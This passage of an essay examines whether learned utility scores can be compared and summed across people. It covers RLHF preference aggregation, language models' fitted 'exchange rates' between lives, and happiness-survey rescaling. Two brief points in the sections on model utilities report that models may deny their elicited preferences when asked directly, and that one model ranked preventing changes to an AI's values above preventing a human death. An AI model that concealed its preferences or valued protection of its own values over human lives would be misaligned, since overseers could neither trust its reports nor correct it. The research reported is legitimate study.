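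*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes the same fit in terms of how much each person's preferences count. It assumes that utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features and that feature differences between the answers in a pair follow a normal distribution. The pooled model then recovers, up to a multiplier, a weighted average of people's utilities, and each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. The variance of one choice is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of picking the first answer. People with stronger preferences choose more predictably, so they get less weight. For example, the variance is 0.105 for someone whose utilities for the two answers differ by 2, and 0.0066 for someone whose utilities differ by 5.

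### Measuring the loss

Distortion measures how much welfare a method can lose by choosing the wrong option. It is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable welfare to the welfare the method obtains. A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best option, and a distortion of 2 means it may obtain only half the achievable welfare.

Distortion also gives a graded alternative to the rescaling test, which only shows whether some rescaling reverses a verdict. For Maya, Noor and Omar, action A gives scores of 2, 5 and 9, and action B gives 4, 5 and 6, so neither action rank-dominates the other. If the true welfare scale is an increasing function of these scores that is never negative, it can be written as a sum of non-negative steps. The ratio of the two totals therefore can't exceed the largest ratio of headcounts at any threshold. Three people reach 4 under B and two do under A, so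 B's total is at most 1.5 times A's. Choosing A thus always secures at least two-thirds of the better total, which is a distortion of 1.5. B's distortion is unlimited because someone reaches 9 under A and nobody does under B.

This calculation needs a meaningful zero, because adding 100 to every welfare score would bring the ratio close to 1 without changing how much anyone gains or loses. For pooled comparisons, a bound also requires a limit on how much one person can have at stake. Suppose 70% of people prefer *y* by 1 unit and 30% prefer *z* by *M* units. Aouad and colleagues show that *y* wins at least 51% of comparisons however large *M* is, so the pooled fit can do unlimited harm. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) reports that without assumptions about utilities, no deterministic voting rule has bounded distortion, and that with many voters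 the best randomized rule picks a candidate at random.

Researchers normalize utilities, for instance by keeping each person's utilities between 0 and 1 or by making them add up to 1 for each person. If Ana likes ten answers equally and Ben likes only one, the second method gives Ana a utility of 0.1 for each answer she likes and Ben a utility of 1 for his. Setting each person's favourites to 1 instead gives Ana and Ben the same utility for any answer they like. A normalization that makes a bound possible can therefore introduce a comparison between people that the data don't contain.

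### How large the loss can be

The bounds are weak when people report exact rankings, which don't show how strongly they prefer one option to another. With *m* options and utilities that sum to 1, the distortion of the best deterministic rule grows as *m*², and that of the best randomized rule as √*m*. Neither bound is much use for a language model, which has an enormous number of possible answers. Ge and colleagues instead assume that people and answers have non-negative features, normalized to sum to 1, and that a person's utility for an answer is the dot product of their features. With *d* known features, the best randomized rule's distortion grows as √*d*, however many answers there are. They also prove that the best deterministic rule's distortion grows at least as fast as *d*² and at most as fast as *d*³.

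Noisy choices allow better bounds. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose according to a Bradley-Terry model with probability σ(*β* × difference). The number *β*, which is the same for everyone, measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

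(*β*/2) × (1 + *e*^(−*β*)) / (1 − *e*^(−*β*)),

even with unlimited people. The formula is the slope of the choice curve at zero divided by its average slope between 0 and 1, so it measures how far the curve is from a straight line.

| *β* | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for the standard pooled fit |
|---|---|---|---|
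| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as people's choices become more reliable, because when people almost always pick what they prefer, a slight preference and a strong one look the same.

The utilities in the opening example fit this framework if we divide them by 5 and set *β* = 5. If each person's less preferred answer is worth 0, the averages are 0.24 for *y* and 0.40 for *z*, so choosing *y* gives a ratio of 1.67. If the majority instead value *y* at 1 and *z* at 0.6, the averages are 0.60 and 0.76, and the ratio is 1.27. The two averages differ by 0.16 in both cases.

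To prove the lower limit, Gölz and colleagues construct a population that splits evenly on every pair of answers. With *β* = 5, about 2.5% of people could value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.01. The special answer's average utility is then about 2.5 times that of any other, but no method can find it from evenly split comparisons. The absolute gap is small, since the averages are only about 0.025 and 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1.

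Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion, even when training must keep the model close to its starting point. The method looks for a random mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average in pairwise comparisons. Under the same restriction, the standard method's distortion can grow exponentially in *β*. This happens when most comparisons involve a popular answer that the starting model almost never gives. The scores of the other answers then mainly reflect how they fare against the popular one, but training has to choose among those other answers.

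### Keeping track of who chose

One remedy is to record which comparisons come from the same person. If each person makes only one comparison, a population in which everyone is indifferent looks the same as one split evenly between people with strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the mix of preferences, under certain assumptions about how those preferences are structured.

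With more comparisons, developers can fit a separate utility function to each person and then combine the functions, as Wojtowicz and colleagues did. This avoids pooling and excludes most rescalings of each person's utilities, but somebody has to choose each person's weight. Doubling a weight has the same effect as doubling that person's unit, which reversed the verdict for Ana and Ben.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, by Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), uses groups instead of individuals. Their method trains one model that can respond differently to members of different, possibly overlapping groups. They prove that, with enough data, it meets Gölz and colleagues' bound for every group at once. If almost everyone in a group shares a favourite answer that the model is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1.

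The method was tested on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The simulated choices always followed the ratings, a case for which the theory provides no guarantee. The method's distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning on the whole population and 1.12 for serving the coffees at random. Both methods that ignored groups raised average welfare compared with random serving but lowered it for several groups. These figures treat a rating point as the same amount of welfare for every taster, so a nonlinear rescaling of the ratings could change them.

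### Counting wins instead of fitting sizes

The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues works with anonymous pooled data. It replaces the usual training loss with a count of how often the model ranks a pair differently from the person who judged it, so the size of the gap between the two scores no longer affects the loss.

Aouad and colleagues proved that the sign estimator ranks answers correctly by average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. Under symmetry, two answers with the same average utility split the votes evenly, so an answer with a higher average wins more than half. The proof doesn't cover the opening example, where the average preference for *y* is −0.8 but 60% of people are 2.8 units above that average and 40% are 4.2 units below it. Answer *y* wins most comparisons, so the sign estimator wrongly picks it too.

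With only two answers, the sign estimator always agrees with the ordinary fit, but they can differ when one set of scores has to fit many pairs. In the example with *w*, the ordinary fit ranks *z* first, while the sign estimator ranks *y* first because *y* wins a majority against every other answer.

To test the method, Aouad and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to play 200 personas based on long interviews with real people, and recorded how likely each persona was to prefer one chatbot answer over another. They fitted a utility function to each persona and treated the average of these functions as the truth. In the space of answer features, the ordinary fit's estimate pointed 63° away from the true average, and the sign estimator's pointed 41° away. Disagreement with the true average about which answer was better fell from about 12% to 8%. The personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption,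 so the method seems to tolerate some violation of it. But the simulation can't test whether one persona's unit of utility is worth as much as another's, because the true average is defined by assuming that it is.

In general, the sign estimator determines only the order of its scores, so it allows any increasing rescaling of them. The order is enough to choose the best answer to one prompt, but not to add scores across prompts. If utility is a weighted sum of known features and the answer pairs vary enough, the only rescaling still allowed is multiplication by a positive number, which rules out logarithms and exponentials.

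### Asking how much people care

Whitfill and Slocum change the data instead. They prove that no algorithm given only ordinal comparisons can always find the best model. In the proof, one language model is better on a medical prompt and another is better on a spelling prompt. One possible developer cares more about the medical prompt, while another cares more about the spelling prompt. Both rank the answers to each prompt identically, so they would produce the same comparisons, and any algorithm would give them the same model, which would be wrong for one of them.

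Unlike the pooling failure, this one can arise with a single developer, provided that the developer never wavers.

To measure strength of preference directly, five annotators stated how much they would hypothetically pay for the better answer. They said this took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing it. Training then uses least squares to fit the difference between the two answers' scores to the stated amount, whereas the ordinary method fits only which answer was chosen.

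In the most direct test, annotators judged two models, on each prompt and overall, that differed on only three prompts. Training on stated amounts favoured a model that the annotator liked at least as much as the other in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on comparisons. In the 48 cases where the methods gave different results, the rates were 92% for stated amounts and 33% for comparisons.

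Whitfill and Slocum also trained chatbots on the full dataset. On unseen pairs, the models trained with and without amounts preferred the right answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When each pair was weighted by its stated amount, the rates were 56.7% and 52.8%. The model trained with amounts was less accurate on matters of style, at 55.6% against 66.7%. Training with amounts thus lowered accuracy somewhat on small improvements and raised it on larger ones, as intended.

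If the amounts measure the developer's values correctly, they rule out every nonlinear rescaling. Whitfill and Slocum proved that a change to the scores preserves all of the developer's preferences between models if and only if it multiplies every score by the same positive number and adds a constant, which may differ between prompts. With people in place of prompts, this is the comparable-differences condition that a utilitarian sum requires.

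But the amounts do not establish that condition for different people. A dollar may matter more to a poor annotator than to a rich one. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation because, they say, multiplying all the scores by a constant changes nothing. That holds only if the constant is the same for every annotator. Suppose one annotator would pay $2 to get *y* instead of *z*, and another would pay $5 to get *z* instead of *y*. In dollars, *z* wins by $3. If their standard deviations are $1 and $5, the adjusted amounts are 2 and 1, and *y* wins by 1. This is less of a problem if the annotators are all estimating the values of the same developer, but summing welfare would require a reason to choose one scale over the other.

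### Inferring strength from other signals

*ResponseRank* (2025) proposes a way to learn strength of preference without asking people to quantify it. The method uses clues such as response time, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is strong. Some people are faster than others, so it sorts comparisons by speed only within a group, such as one annotator's comparisons. Training then encourages larger score gaps for the faster comparisons in each group. If a group contains only one comparison, the loss reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

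The experiments used MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators and four judgments of each pair of answers. Response times didn't help, possibly because annotators also had to answer other questions about each pair. Using the annotators' own labels of slight or clear preference raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, but that gain could be due to chance. Using agreement among the four annotators raised accuracy by 3.0 points and matched the ordinary method's final accuracy with about 30% fewer pairs.

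If the options are rich enough, a complete ranking of all utility differences would rule out all but affine rescalings. ResponseRank has much less information, because it ranks comparisons only within small groups and relies on noisy clues. It discourages scales that put the differences in the wrong order, but many nonlinear rescalings may still fit the data.

Ranking each annotator's comparisons separately also provides no common unit. The ranking can show that Ana cares more about one choice than another, but not whether she cares more than Ben does. Agreement combines different people's judgments, but it measures how many people prefer an answer, not how much each of them cares. In the opening example, *y* wins only 53.1% of comparisons, so agreement would usually suggest a weak preference, even though 40% of people strongly prefer *z*.

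## Exchange rates between lives in language models' fitted utilities

Researchers can also fit scores to choices that a language model makes itself. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this for 23 language models and called the scores utilities. They reported that the utilities of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, implied an exchange rate of about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

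These utilities represent the model's own preferences over outcomes, not welfare scores for individual people. Each utility ranks a whole outcome, such as the rescue of ten people, against outcomes as different as receiving a ceramic coffee mug. A model could rate being saved as equally good for a Japanese and an American patient and still prefer to save the Japanese one. In the later conference version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues say they use "utility" in the decision-theory sense, not as a synonym for utilitarian moral philosophy.

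### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Each question presents two outcomes as observations about the state of the world. It asks which implied state the model would prefer and allows only "A" or "B" as an answer. The main experiment used 500 outcomes, which form roughly 125,000 possible pairs. Mazeika and colleagues used a program to select about 9,000 of these pairs, concentrating on outcomes with similar estimated utilities. They asked about each selected pair 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

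They then assumed that the utility of each outcome varies from one answer to the next, following a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both variances are 0.5, a gap of 1 between the means gives a probability of 84%, and equal means give 50%. This is Thurstone's normal curve with a separate amount of noise for each outcome. The fitted mean is the number that Mazeika and colleagues report as the outcome's utility.

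GPT-4o's fitted utilities predicted its preference in 92.0% of unseen pairs. Utilities fitted to random answers predicted 50.3%, so GPT-4o's choices clearly follow some order. But this accuracy, like that of the ETHICS models, depends only on the order of the scores. Mazeika and colleagues state in their background section that coherent preferences define a utility function only "up to monotonic transformations". The sizes of the gaps between scores come from how often the model changes its answer to the same pair, and GPT-4o seldom did, giving its more frequent choice 90.3% of the time on average.

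### From utilities to an exchange rate

To get exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities of the same good, such as lives saved in one country. For each good, they fitted the curve

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *N* is the number of units, *b* is the utility of a single unit and *a* measures how much the number matters. Doubling the number always adds 0.69*a*, whether it goes from 1 to 2 or from 500 to 1,000.

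Two quantities exchange for each other when their utilities are equal. If two countries have the same slope *a*, the exchange rate is *e* raised to the power (difference in *b*)/*a*, so a rate of ten to one requires *b* to differ by *a* ln 10, or about 2.3*a*. If the slopes differ, the rate depends on how many lives are at stake.

In GPT-4o's fitted utilities, lives in Nigeria and Pakistan had the highest value and lives in the United States the lowest among the eleven countries tested. The blogger Arctotherium, in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, summarizes this as one Nigerian life being worth roughly 20 American lives. By the same method, one atheist life was worth about ten Christian lives. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly.

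A large exchange rate can come from a weak preference between countries when a model's utility curve is flat, meaning that utility changes little with the number of people. Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 0.25 for both countries. A rate of ten to one then requires a utility gap of 0.58, and with variances of 0.5 the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life 72% of the time. If *a* were 1, the same rate would mean choosing the Japanese life 99% of the time.

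### Rescaling preserves indifference

An exchange rate between lives gives the numbers of lives at which a model is indifferent. If ten American lives and one Japanese life have equal utilities, applying the same increasing function to both utilities keeps them equal. Eleven American lives still rank above the Japanese life, and nine still rank below it. Applying a different function to each country's utilities would change the rate, but it would also contradict the model's choices, because the model directly compared lives from different countries.

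We could therefore measure the rate without any scale by offering one Japanese life against a growing number of American lives and noting where the model starts to choose the American lives more than half the time. With the fitted curve, we need fewer questions because it estimates the results for numbers of lives we didn't test, but those estimates depend on the scale.

For example, suppose 10 American lives have a utility of 1, 100 have a utility of 2, and one life in another country has a utility of 1.3. A logarithmic curve through the two American points equates that life with 20 American lives. If we exponentiate all three utilities before fitting the curve, the answer is 16. They are close because 1.3 lies between the two American utilities, so both answers must fall between 10 and 100. But if the other life had a utility of 3, above both American utilities, the first curve would give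 1,000 American lives and the second about 52,000.

With many quantities of a good, we can check whether the curve fits. Mazeika and colleagues found that it usually fitted very well, and they excluded goods for which the mean squared error of the fit exceeded 0.05. That supports using the curve to interpolate on their scale, but the normal noise model helped to determine that scale.

### Adding utilities across groups

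Suppose someone uses two such curves to divide 100 rescues between two groups, choosing the split with the highest sum of the groups' utilities. In this made-up example, the first group's curve has a slope of 2, the second group's has a slope of 1, and *b* is 0 for both. If *n* people in the first group are saved, the total utility is 2 ln *n* + ln(100 − *n*). It is highest when 2/*n* = 1/(100 − *n*), so the first group gets about 67 rescues.

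Taking the exponential of each utility before adding changes the total to *n*² + (100 − *n*). This total is largest when the first group gets all 100 rescues, or 99 if the second group must get at least one.

| Saved in the first group | Saved in the second group | Sum of log utilities | Sum of their exponentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 67 | 11.20 | 1,156 |
| 50 | 50 | 11.74 | 2,550 |
| 67 | 33 | 11.91 | 4,522 |
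| 99 | 1 | 9.19 | 9,802 |

The exchange rates are identical on both scales. Ten lives in the first group equal 100 in the second, because 2 ln 10 = ln 100 and 10² = 100. Rescaling can, however, change which split has the larger sum of utilities, because neither split rank-dominates the other. The sorted utilities are 3.50 and 8.41 for the 67–33 split, and 0 and 9.19 for the 99–1 split.

The division of rescues that maximizes summed utility can be independent of the exchange rate. Suppose the slopes are equal and the rate of ten to one comes entirely from *b*. Maximizing the sum of the log utilities then gives each group 50 rescues, because *b* contributes the same amount to the total however we divide them. If we instead rescale each utility *u* to *e*^(*u*/*a*), which preserves the ten-to-one rate, the total is proportional to 10*n* + (100 − *n*), and maximizing it gives every rescue to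 the favoured group.

A researcher can find out how the model would divide the rescues by asking it to choose between whole splits, such as 67 and 33 versus 99 and 1. Each split would then have a single utility, so the researcher wouldn't have to add utilities.

### The lottery test

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utility of a lottery matches the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. If a lottery gives a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, its utility should be halfway between the utilities of $100 and nothing. They estimated each lottery's utility from forced choices, as for any other outcome. In a second version, the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For instance, they compared the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election with the weighted average of the utilities of individual candidates winning.

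Passing this test for every lottery would rule out nonlinear rescalings of the model's utilities. Suppose nothing has a utility of 0, $100 has a utility of 2, and the even gamble has a utility of 1, exactly the average. Taking exponentials changes these to 1, 7.39 and 2.72. The average of the two prizes is now 4.19, so the gamble fails. In general, a rescaling *f* preserves a pass only if it sends midpoints to midpoints:

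*f*((*u* + *v*)/2) = (*f*(*u*) + *f*(*v*))/2.

The only increasing functions that do this for all *u* and *v* are the affine rescalings.

A model with a logarithmic curve that passes the test must be indifferent between saving 10 people for certain and an even chance of saving 1 or 100, because ln 10 is halfway between ln 1 and ln 100. The gamble saves 50.5 people on average. If the model clearly preferred the gamble, the logarithmic curve could still give correct exchange rates, but it would not be the scale on which the model weighs risks. The paper's examples concern money and elections, not lives.

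The reported mean absolute error falls as models become more capable. Its correlation with accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was −87.4% for lotteries with stated probabilities and −67.6% for those without. But Mazeika and colleagues plot the errors for stated probabilities on an axis marked from 0.3 to 1.0, while the utilities run from about −3 to 3.

An error of 0.3 doesn't rule out large distortions of the scale. For example, the rescaling *f*(*u*) = *u* + 0.15*u*² is strictly increasing between −3 and 3, but it makes a small step at the top of that range worth 19 times as much as the same step at the bottom. If a model passed the test perfectly on the original scale, and we offered it 50/50 gambles between pairs of outcomes drawn evenly from the whole range, its average error on the distorted scale would be only 0.225. Part of the reported error is also estimation noise,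 which may shrink in larger models simply because their answers are more consistent.

A better use of the lotteries would be to search for the increasing function of the fitted utilities that minimizes the error. If the minimum error were almost zero, the transformed utilities would form a cardinal scale for that model that did not depend on the assumed shape of the noise.

Even if a model passed the test perfectly, the test would measure only how strongly the model prefers one outcome to another, including rescues in different countries. It would not measure how much the rescued people gain, so it could not compare one person's welfare with another's. Running the test on the people themselves would not help, because the unit of each person's utility would still be arbitrary. The economist John Harsanyi's argument from lotteries to a utilitarian sum also needs a separate way to compare people's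 units.

### Sensitivity to the prompt

Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different wording, with different option labels, and after long software-engineering logs. The utilities from these versions correlated strongly. But a correlation across a varied list of outcomes mostly reflects large differences, such as the one between a kayak and a devastating asteroid impact. It can stay high even when similar outcomes change order, and exchange rates between lives compare similar outcomes.

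Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, found this pattern when they varied the task in which the question appeared. They asked five models to choose between outcomes either with no surrounding task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Rankings of the 50 outcomes had an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and human lives were among the less stable categories. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in the study, was the most sensitive to context. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions, compared with none in the neutral context.

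No increasing function can undo a change of rank, so these results don't depend on the choice of scale, but the study's headline figure does. Trhlik and colleagues report that exchange rates shifted by a factor of 2.47 between the lowest and highest of the five contexts for the median pair of outcomes. The median was 1.69 for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their rate is one utility divided by another, with "no change" set at zero, rather than the number of lives at which the model is indifferent. If two outcomes have utilities of 2 and 1, the ratio is 2, but cubing every utility makes it 8 while keeping the order and the zero. The factor of 2.47 therefore doesn't measure how much the number of lives would shift.

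A further difficulty is that the original question asks the model to compare two pieces of news, not to save one group and let the other die. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge in their conference version that the model judges each outcome against a baseline that it supplies itself. For example, a model that believed cancer was already cured might give little utility to learning that it had been cured. A model that expects American hospitals to save most patients anyway might treat an American rescue as less of an improvement, and the exchange rate would then partly measure its beliefs about hospitals.

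### Option order

Models also favour one answer letter when they have no clear preference. GPT-4o tended to choose "A" in such cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose "B". When offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o chose whichever came first. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret choosing the same letter in both orders as indifference, and they average the two orders so that it counts as a 50% preference for each option. Averaging improved predictions of unseen choices, which supports their interpretation.

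Order bias also makes the exchange rate less precise. If a model answered "A" in both orders for every amount from $2,000 to $6,000, all those amounts would count as equal to the car, although the model would presumably prefer $6,000 to $2,000. The data would then support a range of rates rather than a single rate. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which infers willingness to pay from models' choices, found that order bias persisted in the larger models it tested. In the smaller ones, the bias was too strong for the researchers to fit their choice model.

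The treatment of refusals matters for the same reason. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the utility fitting and reports a gap between models' utilities and their behaviour. It gives each option half a vote whenever an answer can't be read as a choice. A model that refused to choose between nationalities would therefore look indifferent between them, no matter how many lives the question put on each side.

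### Is more always better?

An exchange rate makes sense only if the model prefers more of a good thing to less. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested a related requirement on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes. This gave 3,000 series, each comparing the seven versions of one outcome with one of the 30. A model passed a series if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

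| Model | Series passed without reasoning | Series passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model did worse than the middle one in both conditions, which counts against Mazeika and colleagues' claim that coherence grows with scale. The standard is strict, since a fall from 50% to 48% at one step fails the whole series. Ajayi and colleagues also left out outcomes that could improve only in quantity, so they didn't directly test whether a model prefers saving 20 people to saving 10. The original exchange rates came from immediate one-letter answers, and Ajayi and colleagues' results suggest that letting a model reason first can change its fitted utilities considerably.

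Asking for numbers instead of choices does not avoid the problem. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asked six models several kinds of numerical question and found that none of the models gave answers that fitted a single utility function measured in dollars. The differences between answers were often large compared with the prices involved. Sometimes the answers to different kinds of question favoured different offers, which means the questions had elicited different preferences, not just different scales.

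## Happiness surveys: how often published results reverse

Economists have run a version of the rescaling test on more than 28,000 estimates from research on happiness. The estimates come from surveys that ask, for example, how satisfied people are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. Researchers compare groups by their average answers, which assumes that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 8 to 9, although the answers only establish that a higher number means more satisfaction. Adding learned welfare scores, as a utilitarian machine does, requires the same assumption, and happiness research is the one field with good evidence on how often results depend on it.

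### Two bell curves and an exponential

Many happiness surveys offer only a few answers, such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". Economists often assume that each group's underlying happiness follows a normal distribution, and estimate its mean from the share of people who chose each answer. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, pointed out that these estimates settle which of two groups is happier on average only if the groups have exactly equal variances, because otherwise some exponential rescaling of happiness reverses the order of the means.

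The reason is a standard formula. If happiness *h* is normal with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the average of *e*^(*ch*) is

*e*^(*cμ* + *c*²*σ*²/2),

where *c* is the steepness of the exponential. A larger variance raises this average because stretching gives extra weight to very happy people. Suppose group A has the higher mean and group B the larger variance. B overtakes A when *cμ*_B + *c*²*σ*_B²/2 exceeds *cμ*_A + *c*²*σ*_A²/2, which happens when

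*c* > 2(*μ*_A − *μ*_B) / (*σ*_B² − *σ*_A²).

If group A has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 1, and group B has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.2, the threshold steepness is 2 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 1. At a steepness of 0.5, A has the higher transformed mean, 1.19 to B's 1.16. The groups tie at 1, and at 1.5 B is higher, with 3.86 to A's 3.58. When the group with the higher mean also has the larger variance, the compressing function −*e*^(−*ch*) reverses the order instead.

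Neither group rank-dominates the other, because B's bell curve is wider and so has a larger share of people at both ends. A has the larger share above any level up to about 1.15, and B has the larger share above any higher level. Only 15% of each group is above 1.15, but a steep enough exponential gives their scores enough weight to reverse the comparison of averages. Estimated variances are almost never identical, so under the normal assumption a reversing function exists for almost every comparison.

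Three survey answers are enough to calculate a mean and a variance, as data from Moving to Opportunity show. This American experiment gave some families in public housing a voucher to rent in an area with little poverty. Among those who used it, 17.4% were later "not too happy" and 26.2% "very happy", against 28.8% and 24.2% of comparable families without one. Suppose the boundary between the lower two answers is at 0 and the boundary between the upper two is at 1. The only normal curve with 28.8% of its area below 0 and 24.2% above 1 has a mean of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.79. The curve for the voucher group has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.63. The voucher group is happier on average, but because its spread is smaller, rescaling happiness with an exponential of steepness above 1.33 reverses the result.

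### Nine findings

In their empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) did the same for nine well-known findings. To show how extreme each rescaling is, they compared the resulting happiness distribution with the American income distribution, which is so skewed that the mean is at the 74th percentile. The table covers six of the nine, with separate rows for men and women where they differ. A negative steepness means compression. The last column applies Bond and Lang's formula to the group with the larger variance, or to an average year for the two trends.

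| Finding if happiness is normal | Steepness that reverses it | Steepness (either sign) that matches the skew of US incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Americans became slightly less happy as the country grew richer | −0.68 | 2.10 |
| Housing vouchers made families happier | 1.33 | 1.62 |
| Married men are happier than single men | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Married women are happier than single women | −2.69 | 0.51 |
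| Married men with children at home are less happy | −0.74 | 0.52 |
| Married women with children at home are less happy | −0.64 | 0.49 |
| American women's happiness fell relative to men's | −4.7 | 2.10 |
| People are less happy in years when they are disabled | 1.41 | 0.50 |

The other three findings concern more than two groups. Happiness is often said to be U-shaped over life, but in Denmark, for example, it rises steadily with age under one strong exponential transformation and falls steadily under the opposite one. In a ranking of 59 countries, Nigeria comes first with a steepness of 1.72 and last with −1.72, while Uzbekistan stays between second and eighth. The last finding is that a percentage point of unemployment harms national happiness as much as 1.73 points of inflation. A steepness of only 0.375 makes a point of each equally harmful, and if happiness is as skewed as US incomes,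 unemployment appears to raise it, though not significantly.

Bond and Lang call their reversing functions plausible, but only some of them are by their own standard, the skew of American incomes. Five of the eight reversals in the table require more skew than that, and the one for married women requires five times the steepness. Bond and Lang concede that average happiness is probably lower among disabled people on a broad range of scales. The standard is also rough, since there is no particular reason for happiness to be distributed like money.

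Bond and Lang also tested whether different groups draw the lines between survey answers in the same places, which bears on person-specific rescalings. The test requires at least four possible answers and assumes that happiness is normally or log-normally distributed. They rejected equal use of the scale in every case they could test. Disabled people, for instance, seem to need less happiness to report high satisfaction. Some of what looks like adaptation to disability may therefore be a change in how people answer.

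### Effects that differ in direction

Schröder and Yitzhaki had raised a similar worry in 2017 about ordinary regressions, which estimate how the average answer changes with one factor, such as income, while holding others constant. They showed that the sign of this estimate (the coefficient) can depend on the numbers assigned to the answers. In *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) showed that this happens only when a factor moves people up in one part of the scale and down in another.

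For each cut-point between neighbouring answers on the scale, their test records whether each person's answer is above it. A separate regression for each cut-point then estimates how the factor changes the share of people above it. The coefficient on the full scale is the sum of these cut-point effects, each multiplied by the size of the step between the two answers. This is the same sum that gave the exact condition for Maya, Noor and Omar, with shares in place of headcounts. The steps can have any positive sizes, so renumbering the answers can reverse the coefficient's sign if and only if some cut-point effects are positive and others are negative.

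The first row of the table fails this condition. For each unit of growth in log income per person, the share of Americans who were "very happy" fell by 5.4 percentage points and the share who were "not too happy" fell by 2.5 points. Average happiness falls if the steps between answers are equal, but rises if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". Kaiser and Vendrik found no choice of steps that makes the rise statistically significant, so this reversal turns weak evidence for a decline into weak evidence for an increase.

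No renumbering of the three answers can reverse the voucher result, because families with vouchers were less often at the bottom and more often at the top. Bond and Lang's reversal depends on differences within the top answer. If happiness is normally distributed, the families without vouchers include more people who are far above the boundary for "very happy", and the exponential transformation gives those people enormous weight. The survey can't show whether these people exist, because it recorded everyone above the boundary in the same way. Kaiser and Vendrik therefore call such reversals highly speculative. Bond and Lang can reply that the survey doesn't rule these people out either, and the disagreement depends partly on whether happiness has an upper limit. A machine with learned welfare scores avoids this problem, since it has an exact number for each person and can check every threshold.

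Kaiser and Vendrik also object that steep exponentials imply that people answer surveys in a very strange way. On a scale from 0 to 10, a steepness of 1 per point makes the step from 9 to 10 about 8,000 times as large as the step from 0 to 1. In German survey data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all the variables of interest.

Their mathematics shows why testing only exponential rescalings can miss a reversal. An exponential makes each step on the scale *r* times the one before, so setting the coefficient to zero gives a polynomial equation in *r*. By Descartes' rule of signs, this equation has at most as many positive solutions as the cut-point effects have changes of sign. If the sign changes once, there is exactly one solution, and the result reverses when *r* passes it. If the sign changes twice, there may be no solution, even though other functions reverse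 the result. The choice between actions D and E, which no exponential could reverse, has two sign changes because the headcount differences are positive, then negative, then positive.

### Splitting at the median

Bloem and Oswald (2022), in *The Analysis of Human Feelings*, proposed a quick check that uses only the order of the answers. It splits people at the median answer and tests whether the factor of interest still has the same effect on which side they are on. Rescaling answers with an increasing function never moves anyone across the median, so the result is the same on every shared scale. Some of the main conclusions of earlier research pass the check, including those about the effect of higher income.

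The median split uses only one cut-point, while a sum depends on all of them. In the three-person choice, action A gives scores of 2, 5 and 9, and action B gives 4, 5 and 6. The median of the six scores is 5, and each action puts one person above it. The check therefore finds no difference, because Maya's two scores fall on one side of the median and Omar's two fall on the other. A result can also pass the check at the median and still reverse because of differences higher or lower on the scale.

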